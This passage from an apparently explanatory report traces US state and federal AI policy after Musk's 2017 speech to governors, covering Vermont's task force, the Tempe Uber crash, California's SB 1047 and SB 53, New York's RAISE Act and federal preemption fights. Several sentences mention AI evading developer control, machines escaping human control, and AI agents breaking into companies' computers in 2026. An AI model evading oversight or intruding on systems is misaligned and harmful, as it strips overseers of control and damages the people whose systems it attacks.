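The objection about present harms has held up best, partly because those harms now overlap more with the ones Musk described. Ford listed cyberwarfare among the near-term dangers that deserved attention first. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Better defences would help against both the near-term dangers and those Musk described, as they would have in 2017. Walsh's list of present harms still gave lawmakers more they could act on than Musk's warning did.

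## What did the states do about AI afterwards?

Musk's session opened Sandoval's year as chair of the National Governors Association, but Sandoval's initiative as chair stayed on transport and energy, which he had chosen before Musk spoke. Its first event was a summit in Denver in October 2017. The agenda in the association's *Energy Innovation Summit* includes sessions on power grids, customer privacy, cybersecurity and worker training, but none on AI. Hickenlooper had told NPR less than three months earlier that he had been thinking a lot about Musk's warning. At the summit, he welcomed the visitors and joined a panel about energy.

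At the second summit, near Las Vegas in January 2018, state officials heard from Uber, Lyft, Amazon and Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. The National Governors Association's *Transportation Innovation Summit* also lists test rides in a self-driving taxi on the programme. The association's *Gov. Sandoval* (2018) quotes Sandoval's optimistic remark that "the science fiction we grew up with is becoming reality".

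The National Governors Association's *Governors Staying Ahead of the Energy Innovation Curve* (2018) reports that the two summits together drew more than 150 officials from 39 states. It is one of two guides for governors that the initiative produced in the summer of 2018, and the other covers transport. Both recommend the same seven strategies, including updating old regulations, training workers and preparing for cyberattacks. When Sandoval presented the guides, he said he had wanted an initiative that "looked to the future with confidence", according to the National Governors Association's *NGA Releases Roadmaps for Governors on Transportation and Energy Innovation* (2018).

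The transport guide, the National Governors Association's *Governors Staying Ahead of the Transportation Innovation Curve* (2018), recalls that Musk "made news" in Providence by predicting that almost all new cars would drive themselves within ten years. His warning about AI had made much bigger news, but the guide lists AI only as one of several technologies he discussed. Its long list of concerns about self-driving cars includes crashes, lost jobs, lost parking revenue and hacking, which Musk had discussed with Burgum. The list does not include an AI that its owners cannot control.

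The guide is closer to Musk's other message to the governors, that they should get rid of old regulations. It describes the "Red Flag Laws" of the late 1800s, which required a man carrying a red flag to walk in front of a motor vehicle, as a case of wrongly applying old rules to new technology. Musk had told almost the same story, with a lantern instead of a flag. The guide may not have got it from him, since people who dislike regulation have long told it.

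AI came up again at the association's next winter meeting, when Ginni Rometty, the head of IBM, talked to governors about how AI and other technologies would affect the workforce. The same question had led Sandoval to raise AI with Musk. Governors already ran training programmes and worried about employment, so they could act on a talk about jobs.

### The group that Hickenlooper suggested

There is no sign that Hickenlooper formed the bipartisan group of governors he had suggested to NPR to work on AI. He did bring governors together on other subjects. Daily Energy Insider's *Seven-state electric vehicle corridor announced at National Governors Association meeting* reports his announcement at the Denver summit that seven western states would work together on a corridor for electric cars. By the following summer, the transport guide listed eight states, including Ducey's Arizona.

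Governors know how to build a charging corridor. Each state can put chargers along its own highways, and drivers will notice any gap at the border. By comparison, the only job Musk had given Hickenlooper on AI was to learn about it.

The speech also seems to have faded from most governors' memories, although Hickenlooper told NPR three days after the session that "everyone was spellbound". For its 2025 article on Musk's appearance, NBC News asked nearly 20 governors who had attended what they remembered. Only Terry McAuliffe, who had handed the chair to Sandoval that day, recalled the talk in detail. Scott Pattison, the association's director at the time, did not remember it.

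People forget most speeches within eight years, and by 2025 Musk had become so divisive that some former governors may not have wanted to reminisce about him. A person can also act on a warning and later forget where it came from. But if several governors had gone home from Providence and started work on AI because of Musk, more than one of them would probably remember him well.

### Task forces, a resolution and job interviews

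Phil Scott of Vermont, who had asked Musk about solar panels on cars, signed a law in May 2018 that set up a state task force on AI. The task force had to recommend how Vermont should use AI in government, help the industry grow responsibly, and regulate it. Brian Cina, a state representative, had introduced the bill early in 2017, months before Musk spoke, although its approach looks much like Musk's advice to learn first and write rules later.

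The task force finished its work in January 2020. It recommended a permanent commission and a code of ethics, but no new regulations specific to AI. Musk had told Ducey that people would be extremely afraid once they were aware of AI, but the task force studied it for more than a year and did not ask for such regulations. However, the task force had no power to look inside the leading AI companies, which were all in other states or countries, and Musk thought government lacked this kind of insight. In 2022 Vermont created a division of AI within its state government, whose first jobs included listing the automated systems that state agencies were using.

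California's legislature came closer to Musk's subject in August 2018, when it adopted a resolution by Kevin Kiley, a Republican assemblyman, supporting the Asilomar AI Principles. The 23 principles came out of the January 2017 conference where Musk had joked that superintelligence was impossible. Two of them are that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that people should work to reduce catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact.

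Musk was connected to the resolution through the Future of Life Institute rather than through his speech in Providence. He had given money to the institute, which organised the conference, and had signed the principles. The institute named him among the signatories when it announced the legislature's vote. His money probably did more for the resolution than his speech did. The resolution had no legal force, so no company had to change anything.

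In 2019 New York created a temporary commission to study how to regulate AI, robotics and automation. Its subjects included jobs, confidential information, and who should be liable when a machine breaks the law. Alabama created a commission the same year to advise on the growth of AI and its use in the state. Lawmakers seem to have had in mind technology that was already on the market or close to it, though either commission could have discussed superintelligence.

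Illinois went further in 2019 by regulating how companies used AI. Some employers had begun using it to analyse video interviews with job applicants. The state's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which took effect in January 2020, requires these employers to tell applicants about the AI beforehand, explain how it works, and get their consent. They must also delete an applicant's video within 30 days if the applicant asks. Musk's critics had wanted governments to work on present-day problems like this one. Neither this act nor the measures in Vermont, New York and Alabama appear to mention Musk.

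The National Conference of State Legislatures found that in both 2021 and 2022, lawmakers in at least 17 states introduced general AI bills or resolutions, and four states enacted one. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2024 lawmakers in at least 45 states were introducing AI bills. In 2025 lawmakers in all 50 states did, and 38 states adopted about 100 measures. The conference counted a wider range of bills in the later years, which exaggerates the growth a little. But lawmakers plainly became much more active on AI after they and their voters had used a chatbot, more than five years after Musk's speech.

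Most of the new laws still dealt with how people use AI. For example, Colorado passed a law in 2024, five years after Hickenlooper left the governor's office, to stop AI from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Lawmakers delayed it before it took effect.

### Arizona and the self-driving cars

Doug Ducey, who had objected in Providence to regulating AI before understanding it, took the same approach to self-driving cars. In August 2015 he ordered Arizona's agencies to support testing them on public roads, and the state did not require a special permit. Uber moved its test cars to Phoenix in 2016 because it refused to get the permit that California required, which cost $150. On 1 March 2018 Ducey added some rules for cars with nobody at the wheel, including one that required their makers to confirm that a car could bring itself to a safe stop if its system failed.

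On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car travelling at about 40 miles an hour hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The safety driver behind the wheel was watching a television show on her phone.

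Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona, calling the video of it "disturbing and alarming". Uber closed its programme there in May. Ducey did not suspend the other companies' tests, and in 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix.

Supporters of reactive regulation can cite much of this story in their favor. Ducey acted within days against the company responsible, and the state's residents kept access to a technology that may eventually save many lives. If the state had frightened every developer away in 2015, Arizonans might still be waiting for it.

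But the safety board listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the causes of the crash. The state could have asked Uber for a safety plan before letting its cars onto the road. Someone reading that plan might have noticed that the software did not account for jaywalkers and that nothing would brake in an emergency if the driver was distracted. Officials could have asked for the plan with little effort and without predicting the future of AI.

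Ducey could also react quickly because the harm was easy to see. Police knew within minutes where the crash had happened and whose car was involved, and the company obeyed when the governor told it to stop. Musk had warned that an AI spread across computer networks could manipulate people into a war. People might not find out that such an AI was responsible until long afterwards, and a governor could not stop it by ordering a company to take its cars off the road.

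### From a veto to laws on frontier AI

States eventually passed laws on the kind of AI Musk had talked about. These frontier AI laws are aimed at developers of the most capable general AI models, rather than at people who use AI to screen job applicants or drive cars. California's legislature passed the first such bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws.

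| Measure | What became of it | Whom it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | A safety plan, a way to shut the model down, yearly audits, and no release if there is an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Mainly frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers |
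| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

A laptop that does a trillion calculations a second would need about three million years to do 10²⁶ of them, so only a few rich companies train models of this size. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, intended the bill to cover only those companies. The bill's findings say that future AI could help people create biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. Musk supported the bill, but its findings do not mention him or his warning in Providence.

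Newsom objected that a law based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model in a risky setting. But in his veto message he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", which is more or less what Musk had told the governors.

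Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise the state. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who had answered Musk's 2017 warning by saying that machines have only human values. The group's June 2025 report recommended, among other things, that companies disclose more about their safety practices and that government collect reports of incidents. Wiener based SB 53 on this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

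SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One cause the law lists is a model evading the control of its developer or user. That would have sounded strange in a state law in 2017, and it is quite close to what Musk feared. But the threshold is far below the end of civilization, so a legislator could vote for SB 53 while rejecting Musk's talk of existential risk.

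The law also gives government some of the insight into AI companies that Musk had asked for. A company must publish its plans for handling catastrophic risks and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the authorities. SB 53 does not let the state make companies pause until their AI is safe, a power Musk wanted regulators to have. SB 1047 came a little closer, because it would have forbidden developers to release a model that was too dangerous.

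In New York, Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores pointed out that leading companies had already promised to have safety plans, and argued that a law would keep them from abandoning those promises under competitive pressure. This is a modest version of Musk's race argument. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. She presented the result as a shared standard for two leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which would matter little to a company with billions in revenue, though bad publicity might matter more.

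Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can show officials whether a company is following its published safety framework, which is roughly the kind of check Arizona lacked before the Tempe crash.

Governors moved faster after AI agents broke into other companies' computers in the summer of 2026 and the heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown. On 18 September, Newsom ordered his officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies and "kill switches" for developers to shut down their systems (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). Musk had described a similar switch to Burgum in 2017, but only for cars. Josh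 Shapiro of Pennsylvania had set out his own plans in a speech the day before Newsom's order. Both governors admitted that a state has limited power over a global technology. As likely presidential candidates, they also had a political reason to be seen acting.

### Governors and federal preemption

All of these state laws would be at risk if Congress chose federal preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. Governors were already uneasy about preemption during Sandoval's initiative. The 2018 transport guide warned that Congress could override many existing state laws on self-driving cars if it wrote a federal law too broadly.

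In 2025 the argument spread to AI in general, when Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the proposal. State attorneys general also objected, and when the proposal returned that autumn, 36 of them from both parties signed a letter against it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

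The White House kept trying to limit state regulation of AI. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a single, "minimally burdensome" national policy that would override conflicting state laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a draft bill in June 2026 would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. The bill would presumably have blocked laws like SB 53 but left many rules on how people use AI in place.

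Republican governors had to disagree with a president of their own party on this. Spencer Cox of Utah did so politely in February 2026. According to Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026), he supported the administration's wish to unleash American AI, but not at the expense of state laws that keep people safe. He was especially worried about the harm new technologies were doing to children.

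On 1 October 2026 the association's new chair, Wes Moore of Maryland, announced that he was forming a bipartisan group of governors to respond to the threats from AI. Hickenlooper had suggested much the same thing nine years earlier, but Moore said he was doing it because the White House and Congress were failing to act (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). "The governors cannot just sit on our hands," he said. In the month before, governors in Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia had signed orders or taken other steps to set standards for AI.

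Moore also told Sloan that parts of an AI order he had signed in 2024 were "antiquated now". They had gone out of date in less than three years, which supports Ducey's worry about writing rules before anybody understands the technology. This hurts Musk's side less than it seems to, because this regulation, at least, wasn't permanent, and Moore could replace it by signing a new order.

The National Governors Association published its principles for governing AI on 22 November 2026. They came from the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, led by Moore, Cox, Mike Braun of Indiana and Josh Stein of North Carolina. The council's name resembles the White House's language, but in the association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) Moore says governors agree that "humans must stay in control".

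The principles would have the federal government handle national and international risks from AI development, while states protect their residents and govern how people and organisations use AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘Humans must stay in control’* that the plan also calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models and would require developers to report serious safety incidents and security breaches. The governors want safeguards to match "credible, evidence-based risks" and to be reviewed regularly as the technology changes.

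This division of labour is sensible, because Utah can decide what a chatbot may say to a Utah teenager but can't do much about an AI that a company is training in another state. But in November 2026 the only American frontier AI laws were state laws. If Congress accepted the governors' division and then passed a weak law, or none, the country could have less oversight of advanced AI than California, New York and Illinois had already provided. The four governors seem to have seen this problem, because they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and to work with the states on national standards.

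Jobs have stayed on the governors' agenda. The National Governors Association's *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work* promised governors a separate guide to the subject by November 2026, and the new principles call for help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The governors now have more to say to Washington about existential risk than they did in 2017, but they are no longer trying to impress Musk. In an interview three days after the principles came out, Moore criticised both Musk and Trump over AI regulation (Curi, 2026, *The people who are supposed to be helping to protect us*).

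## What did Washington do about advanced AI afterwards?

When Musk told the governors that the government "does not even have insight" into AI, federal officials had already considered the danger he described. They had decided that it should have little effect on what they did.

### Washington before the speech

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council report that critics of Musk cited against him in 2017, has about a page on "General AI", meaning a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The White House report describes how superintelligent machines might escape human control and leave people "extinct at worst", and notes that "some influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to these fears. Musk was presumably one of them. The report concludes that the idea "should have little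 impact on current policy". Kambhampati was mistaken when he told Inverse that it had left superintelligence out because it was not a valid concern.

They reasoned that, for the near future, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund research on the longer-term ones. If that is right, Musk's warning could have been entirely true and officials would still have had nothing new to do. The argument works well for safety research, which is cheap and probably useful either way, but not for the pause that Musk described to Sandoval, which is very costly and makes sense only if the fears are justified.

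The officials also seem to have been too confident that human-level AI was very unlikely before 2036. Their report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with calling it very unlikely just four years earlier. The officials considered such predictions highly uncertain, but that is a reason to doubt their own forecast as well as the survey.

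The report advised agencies to hire technical experts and to check whether existing rules, such as those on car safety, already covered the risks. The White House had received 161 comments from the public before Musk spoke in Providence, and the commenters generally thought broad regulation of AI research would be unwise for the time being. MIRI, a Californian research group that had worried about superintelligence for years, quotes a selection in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed research on how to halt a capable AI in an emergency. Hagemann, who would later cite the report against Musk, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

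The report's recommendations on monitoring come closest to what Musk wanted. A committee of officials from many agencies would track AI's progress towards a list of milestones and report regularly to senior leaders. The government would also watch progress in other countries, and companies would keep officials informed about their own. But the companies didn't have to do this, and the report warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made them more secretive. The agency Musk proposed could have improved on this if Congress had given it the power to demand information.

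President Obama told the magazine Wired that autumn that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who worry about superintelligent machines, in a passage that MIRI quotes. The remark gives some independent support to Musk's claim that he had warned Obama about AI, though Obama did not say that Musk had asked for regulation. Obama thought it prudent to look for signs that general intelligence was on the way. He expected people to see it coming, perhaps decades later, and work out what to do.

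Congress held its first hearing devoted to AI on 30 November 2016. According to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), the senators asked about long-term risks and referred to Musk's remark about "summoning the demon". Inverse reported that Senator Bill Nelson of Florida also cited Musk's prediction that robots would take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living.

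One of the witnesses was Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which Musk then co-chaired with Altman. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he asked the government to invest in "careful monitoring of the state of the field" and to forecast its progress. OpenAI had therefore asked federal lawmakers to seek insight into AI more than seven months before Musk called for it. The senators seemed more interested in removing barriers to innovation, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016).

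The Trump administration was even less interested. On 24 March 2017, the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that AI taking people's jobs was "not even on our radar screen" and 50 to 100 years away, according to Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017). He was not talking about extinction, but an administration that did not expect AI to replace workers for at least 50 years was unlikely to create an agency to stop it from destroying civilization.

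Representatives John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, launched a House caucus on AI in May 2017. Delaney had first founded it in 2015, according to his office's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*. Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) reported that the caucus had no clear legislative agenda and mainly wanted to show lawmakers that AI "isn't evil". Delaney complained that his colleagues thought of the *Terminator* films when they heard about AI.

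### Bills, commissions and orders

Between the speech and the release of ChatGPT, Congress and the White House produced a fair number of documents about AI. Musk's name does not appear in any of the bills, laws, orders or guidance in this table.

| Measure | General AI or loss of control | Compared with the agency Musk proposed |
|---|---|---|
| FUTURE of AI Act, December 2017 (a bill that did not pass) | Defines general AI, but has nothing on loss of control | A small step towards it: an advisory committee |
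| White House summit, May 2018 | An official dismissed fears of "worst-case scenarios" | Away from it |
| National Security Commission on AI, August 2018 | The law covers the risks of military AI, not general AI | A step towards insight, but temporary and focused on security |
| House subcommittee report, September 2018 | Sets general AI aside as underdeveloped | No new agency; a review of existing rules |
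| Executive order, February 2019 | Neither | Away from it: fewer barriers to AI |
| Guidance to agencies, November 2020 | Puts general AI outside its scope | Away from it: no "precautionary approach" |
| National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | Neither | A small step towards it: a coordinating office and an advisory committee |

The FUTURE of AI Act was the first AI bill to follow Musk's speech in Providence. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, Delaney and several colleagues introduced it on 12 December 2017. U.S. Congress' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) would have created a committee to advise the Secretary of Commerce, with 19 voting members from companies, universities, civil society and labour unions. The committee would have had 540 days to report on jobs, bias, privacy, education and many other subjects. It could have advised on general AI, but the bill's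 long list of subjects does not include an AI that people cannot control.

The bill's definition of general AI, the part closest to Musk's subject, takes its wording from the Obama White House's 2016 report. Both define general AI as a "notional future" system with "apparently intelligent behavior at least as advanced as a person". The bill would also have let private donors pay for up to half of the committee's work, an odd arrangement for a body advising on such a rich industry.

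The bill's sponsors consulted groups including R Street, a libertarian think tank. It advised them not to create a commission that could write its own rules, according to Nextgov's *Congress wants to set the stage for AI regs* (2017). Caleb Watney of R Street said that people knew so little about how AI would develop that any specific regulation was very unlikely to have its intended effect. Ducey had made the same objection, which counts against detailed rules more than against an agency that only gathers information.

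Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a bill for an independent AI commission, according to EPIC's *Support for Bills Establishing Oversight of AI Grows in Congress* (2017). This was closer to the agency Musk had proposed, but the AI bill Schatz introduced in 2018 dealt with the government's own use of the technology.

The House version of the FUTURE of AI Act went to a subcommittee in May 2018, the last action that ProPublica lists. Parts of the bill reappeared in later laws. The defence act of August 2018 has a very similar definition of AI but omits the passage on general AI, and the National AI Initiative Act created an advisory committee under the Secretary of Commerce.

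Defense One (2018) reported that the Trump White House argued it was too early for government to get involved and that oversight could stifle AI's growth. At a summit for American companies on 10 May 2018, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts". He did not name Musk, but his remark clearly rejected the case for acting before harm occurs.

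In the House, Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired three hearings on AI that spring. His subcommittee's report in September dealt only with narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks. Lawmakers were still hearing about general AI, which Brockman discussed at a separate House hearing in June, but they seem to have thought that jobs, privacy and bias needed their attention sooner.

Trump's executive order of February 2019 directed federal agencies to put more effort into AI research, share data and train workers. The guidance that followed in November 2020 formally instructed them to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard. This was close to the opposite of the precaution Musk had urged more than three years earlier.

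### Did the speech have any influence?

Signs that the speech influenced federal policy could include a lawmaker crediting it, a proposal that first appeared after it, wording taken from it, or governors lobbying Congress for Musk's agency. There is some evidence of the first, from Delaney.

In *Time to get smart on artificial intelligence*, published in The Hill, Delaney quoted Musk's words to the governors. He disagreed with them but called Musk's "dramatic statement" a "challenge to lawmakers to start seriously examining this topic". He then wrote that this was "precisely why" he had launched the AI caucus. The speech can't have been the reason, because he had launched the caucus two months earlier and had founded the original one two years before that. Delaney was probably using a famous man's warning to draw attention to work he was already doing, which is a small form of influence.

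By October, the caucus was arguing against the warning. In an interview with National Public Radio, published as GBH's *Lawmakers* (2017), Olson said that Musk was playing on people's fear of change and that AI taking over the world "won't happen". Delaney said there would be "a thousand opportunities for human intervention" before drones could kill 10,000 people by themselves. This is a reasonable hope if AI develops slowly and people use those opportunities, but Musk's complaint was that they were not using them.

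Work on the FUTURE of AI Act also began before Musk's speech. Axios' *Senator wants administration to reckon with A.I* reported that Cantwell was circulating a draft, and other outlets had picked up the story by 11 July 2017, four days before Musk spoke. That draft already included the advisory board. The speech might still have helped the bill win sponsors, but they did not give it as a reason. In *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), a release from Cantwell's office, they talk about growth, jobs and privacy.

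China better explains much of what Washington did. On 20 July 2017, five days after the speech, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Delaney told Bloomberg Law that the lack of a US national strategy like those of Japan, China and Canada "struck me as a huge problem". When France published its strategy in 2018, he argued that the United States should do the same.

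The Chinese plan's influence, like that of Musk's speech, has to be judged against the order of events, and the timing doesn't fit perfectly. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the 2016 hearing, had already warned about losing the lead in AI to China, according to Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. So the plan strengthened a fear that some lawmakers already had. Cruz was still voicing that fear at a Senate hearing in 2023, when he cautioned that a new "regulatory superstructure" would make America less competitive against China, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* reports. He raised China's 2030 goal again in 2025, according to PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*.

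The two explanations also predict different policies. A government worried about China would pay for research, train workers, remove barriers and study military AI. A government worried by Musk's warning would examine the leading laboratories and ask how people might lose control of the systems being built there. From 2017 to 2021, Washington took nearly all of the first set of measures and almost none of the second. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned in its 2021 final report that America was not prepared to compete in the age of AI.

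Commercial progress explains most of the rest. Companies were testing self-driving cars on public roads and using algorithms to make decisions about people, which is enough to explain why the bills covered jobs, privacy and bias. Companies also explained AI to Congress directly. An IBM executive attended the AI caucus's first briefing, about two weeks before Musk went to Providence.

The measures look much as one would expect if Musk had not mentioned AI to the governors. The speech may still have had some effect. For example, a staff member may have watched the video and argued for an extra hearing without anyone recording why.

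### Raimondo's institute

The release of ChatGPT changed this, as it did in the states. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the leading company in the field, told senators that he favored creating a new agency to license the most capable AI models. His proposal was closer to Musk's than anything Congress had considered in 2017.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. California's SB 1047 later used the same threshold. Two days after the order, the administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks.

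The Commerce Secretary was Gina Raimondo, who had hosted the 2017 meeting as governor of Rhode Island. There is no sign that Musk's warning led her to set up the institute six years later. Her private conversation with him in Providence was about selling cars, and she does not appear to have credited his speech. The institute went to her department because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards, was already there. Britain, which had sent no one to the Providence meeting, set up a similar institute at the same time.

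Still, the institute was the closest the United States had come to the agency Musk described to Ducey. It hired people who understood AI, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their new models before and after release. It could not write binding rules or order a pause, but Musk had said that gaining insight should come first. Together with Biden's reporting requirement, the institute gave officials information about the leading companies that they had not had in 2017.

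However, the companies let the institute test their models voluntarily, and Congress had not established it by law, so the next president could change it as he liked. Biden's order also did not bear out Musk's claim to the governors that regulations are immortal. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued.

In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for far too long. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because Lutnick kept the centre as the companies' main government contact for testing, still under voluntary agreements. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign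 AI. That September it published tests of DeepSeek's models.

So the centre can still provide some of the insight Musk asked for. Its work on Chinese models also partly fills a gap in his argument, since he had not said how the government would learn about foreign competitors. But its 2025 mandate does not let it demand a model from a company that refuses to cooperate, so this voluntary system is likely to work worst with the company that most needs watching.

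### Hickenlooper and Burgum in Washington

John Hickenlooper, the governor who said he could not stop thinking about Musk's warning, became a senator in 2021 and has worked on AI a good deal. On 12 September 2023, the day before Musk attended a private Senate forum on AI, Hickenlooper chaired a hearing on how much AI companies should disclose about their systems. In *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hickenlooper (2023) discussed ChatGPT, scams, fraud, cyberattacks and the use of people's data, but did not mention Musk, Providence or the end of civilization.

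In February 2024, Senator John Hickenlooper proposed that qualified outsiders audit AI companies. "We can't let an industry with so many unknowns and potential harms police itself," he said, according to his office's *Hickenlooper Charts Path for AI Regulation* (2024). That July he introduced a bill to have NIST write voluntary guidelines for such auditors. These proposals were more definite than the answer Musk had given when Hickenlooper asked him what leaders should do.

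Some of this continues what Hickenlooper said in 2017. He worried then that an AI could shut off a city's power or water. *Hickenlooper Chairs Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper, 2023) reports that in 2023 he and a Republican colleague asked the White House what it was doing about AI's threat to the country's cyber infrastructure. He had also argued in 2017 that an established industry fights new rules. He made a similar point in 2024, when he asked whether Americans wanted to repeat with AI the "self-policing tragedy" of social media.

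Musk may well have started Hickenlooper thinking about AI. Hickenlooper said as much three days after the speech, and his later work is more plausibly linked to it than any other governor's. But by 2023, senators who had not been at the Providence meeting were proposing similar things, and Hickenlooper's own explanations of his work start with ChatGPT and social media.

Doug Burgum, who had asked Musk about hackers, became Secretary of the Interior in 2025 and also leads Trump's council on energy. He wants more power stations, partly so that America can run more data centres than China. In September 2025 he told a gas-industry conference in Milan that losing the AI arms race for lack of electricity was the real existential threat, not climate change. Musk had used almost the same phrase to Burgum and the other governors eight years earlier, but to describe AI itself. Burgum does not seem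 to have mentioned Musk's speech or been persuaded by it.

### Who could stop a dangerous training run?

For a while in 2025, Washington and the AI companies moved further from Musk's proposal. In May, Altman and three other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach. *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) called this a notable shift for Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two years before.

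But superintelligence was becoming a more respectable subject in Congress, partly because of concern about China. In June 2025 Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States was in two races with China. One was for commercial and military advantage, which lawmakers understood. The other was towards artificial superintelligence, which he said got less attention because nothing like it had happened before. Presenting superintelligence as a race with China was a clever way to get a hearing for the warning, since lawmakers in 2017 had treated China as a reason to ignore warnings like Musk's.

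The most serious proposal came in November 2026, in the second part of Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wants a law that requires AI companies to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

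This covers both things Musk asked for in Providence. Evaluators inside a laboratory would give the government far more insight than the voluntary agreements do, and the power to block training would let it stop a company until officials were satisfied. Amodei's version is narrower because he opposes a general pause and wants the government to act against particular dangers. It is also much more detailed, so Ducey would have had specific proposals to object to.

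Amodei was working on the problem before Musk took it to the governors, so the proposal did not originate with Musk's speech. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on which Amodei was lead author, discussed how AI systems might behave in ways their designers did not intend. The White House report discussed that paper, and Brockman cited it to the Senate.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was seeking rules to protect itself from competitors. Large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones. But the power to block dangerous training would first affect the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic.

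No federal law yet gives the government that power. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and could try to pass one, but they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

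## What did Musk do next, and does it bear on the warning?

Sacks accused Amodei of asking for rules that would protect his own company, and people have long suspected Musk of something similar. The evidence about Musk is unusually good because his 2024 lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission, brought out private emails from the weeks around the Providence session. OpenAI (2024) published a selection of them as *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while fighting him in court, so the selection probably doesn't show him at his best.

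### The emails of summer 2017

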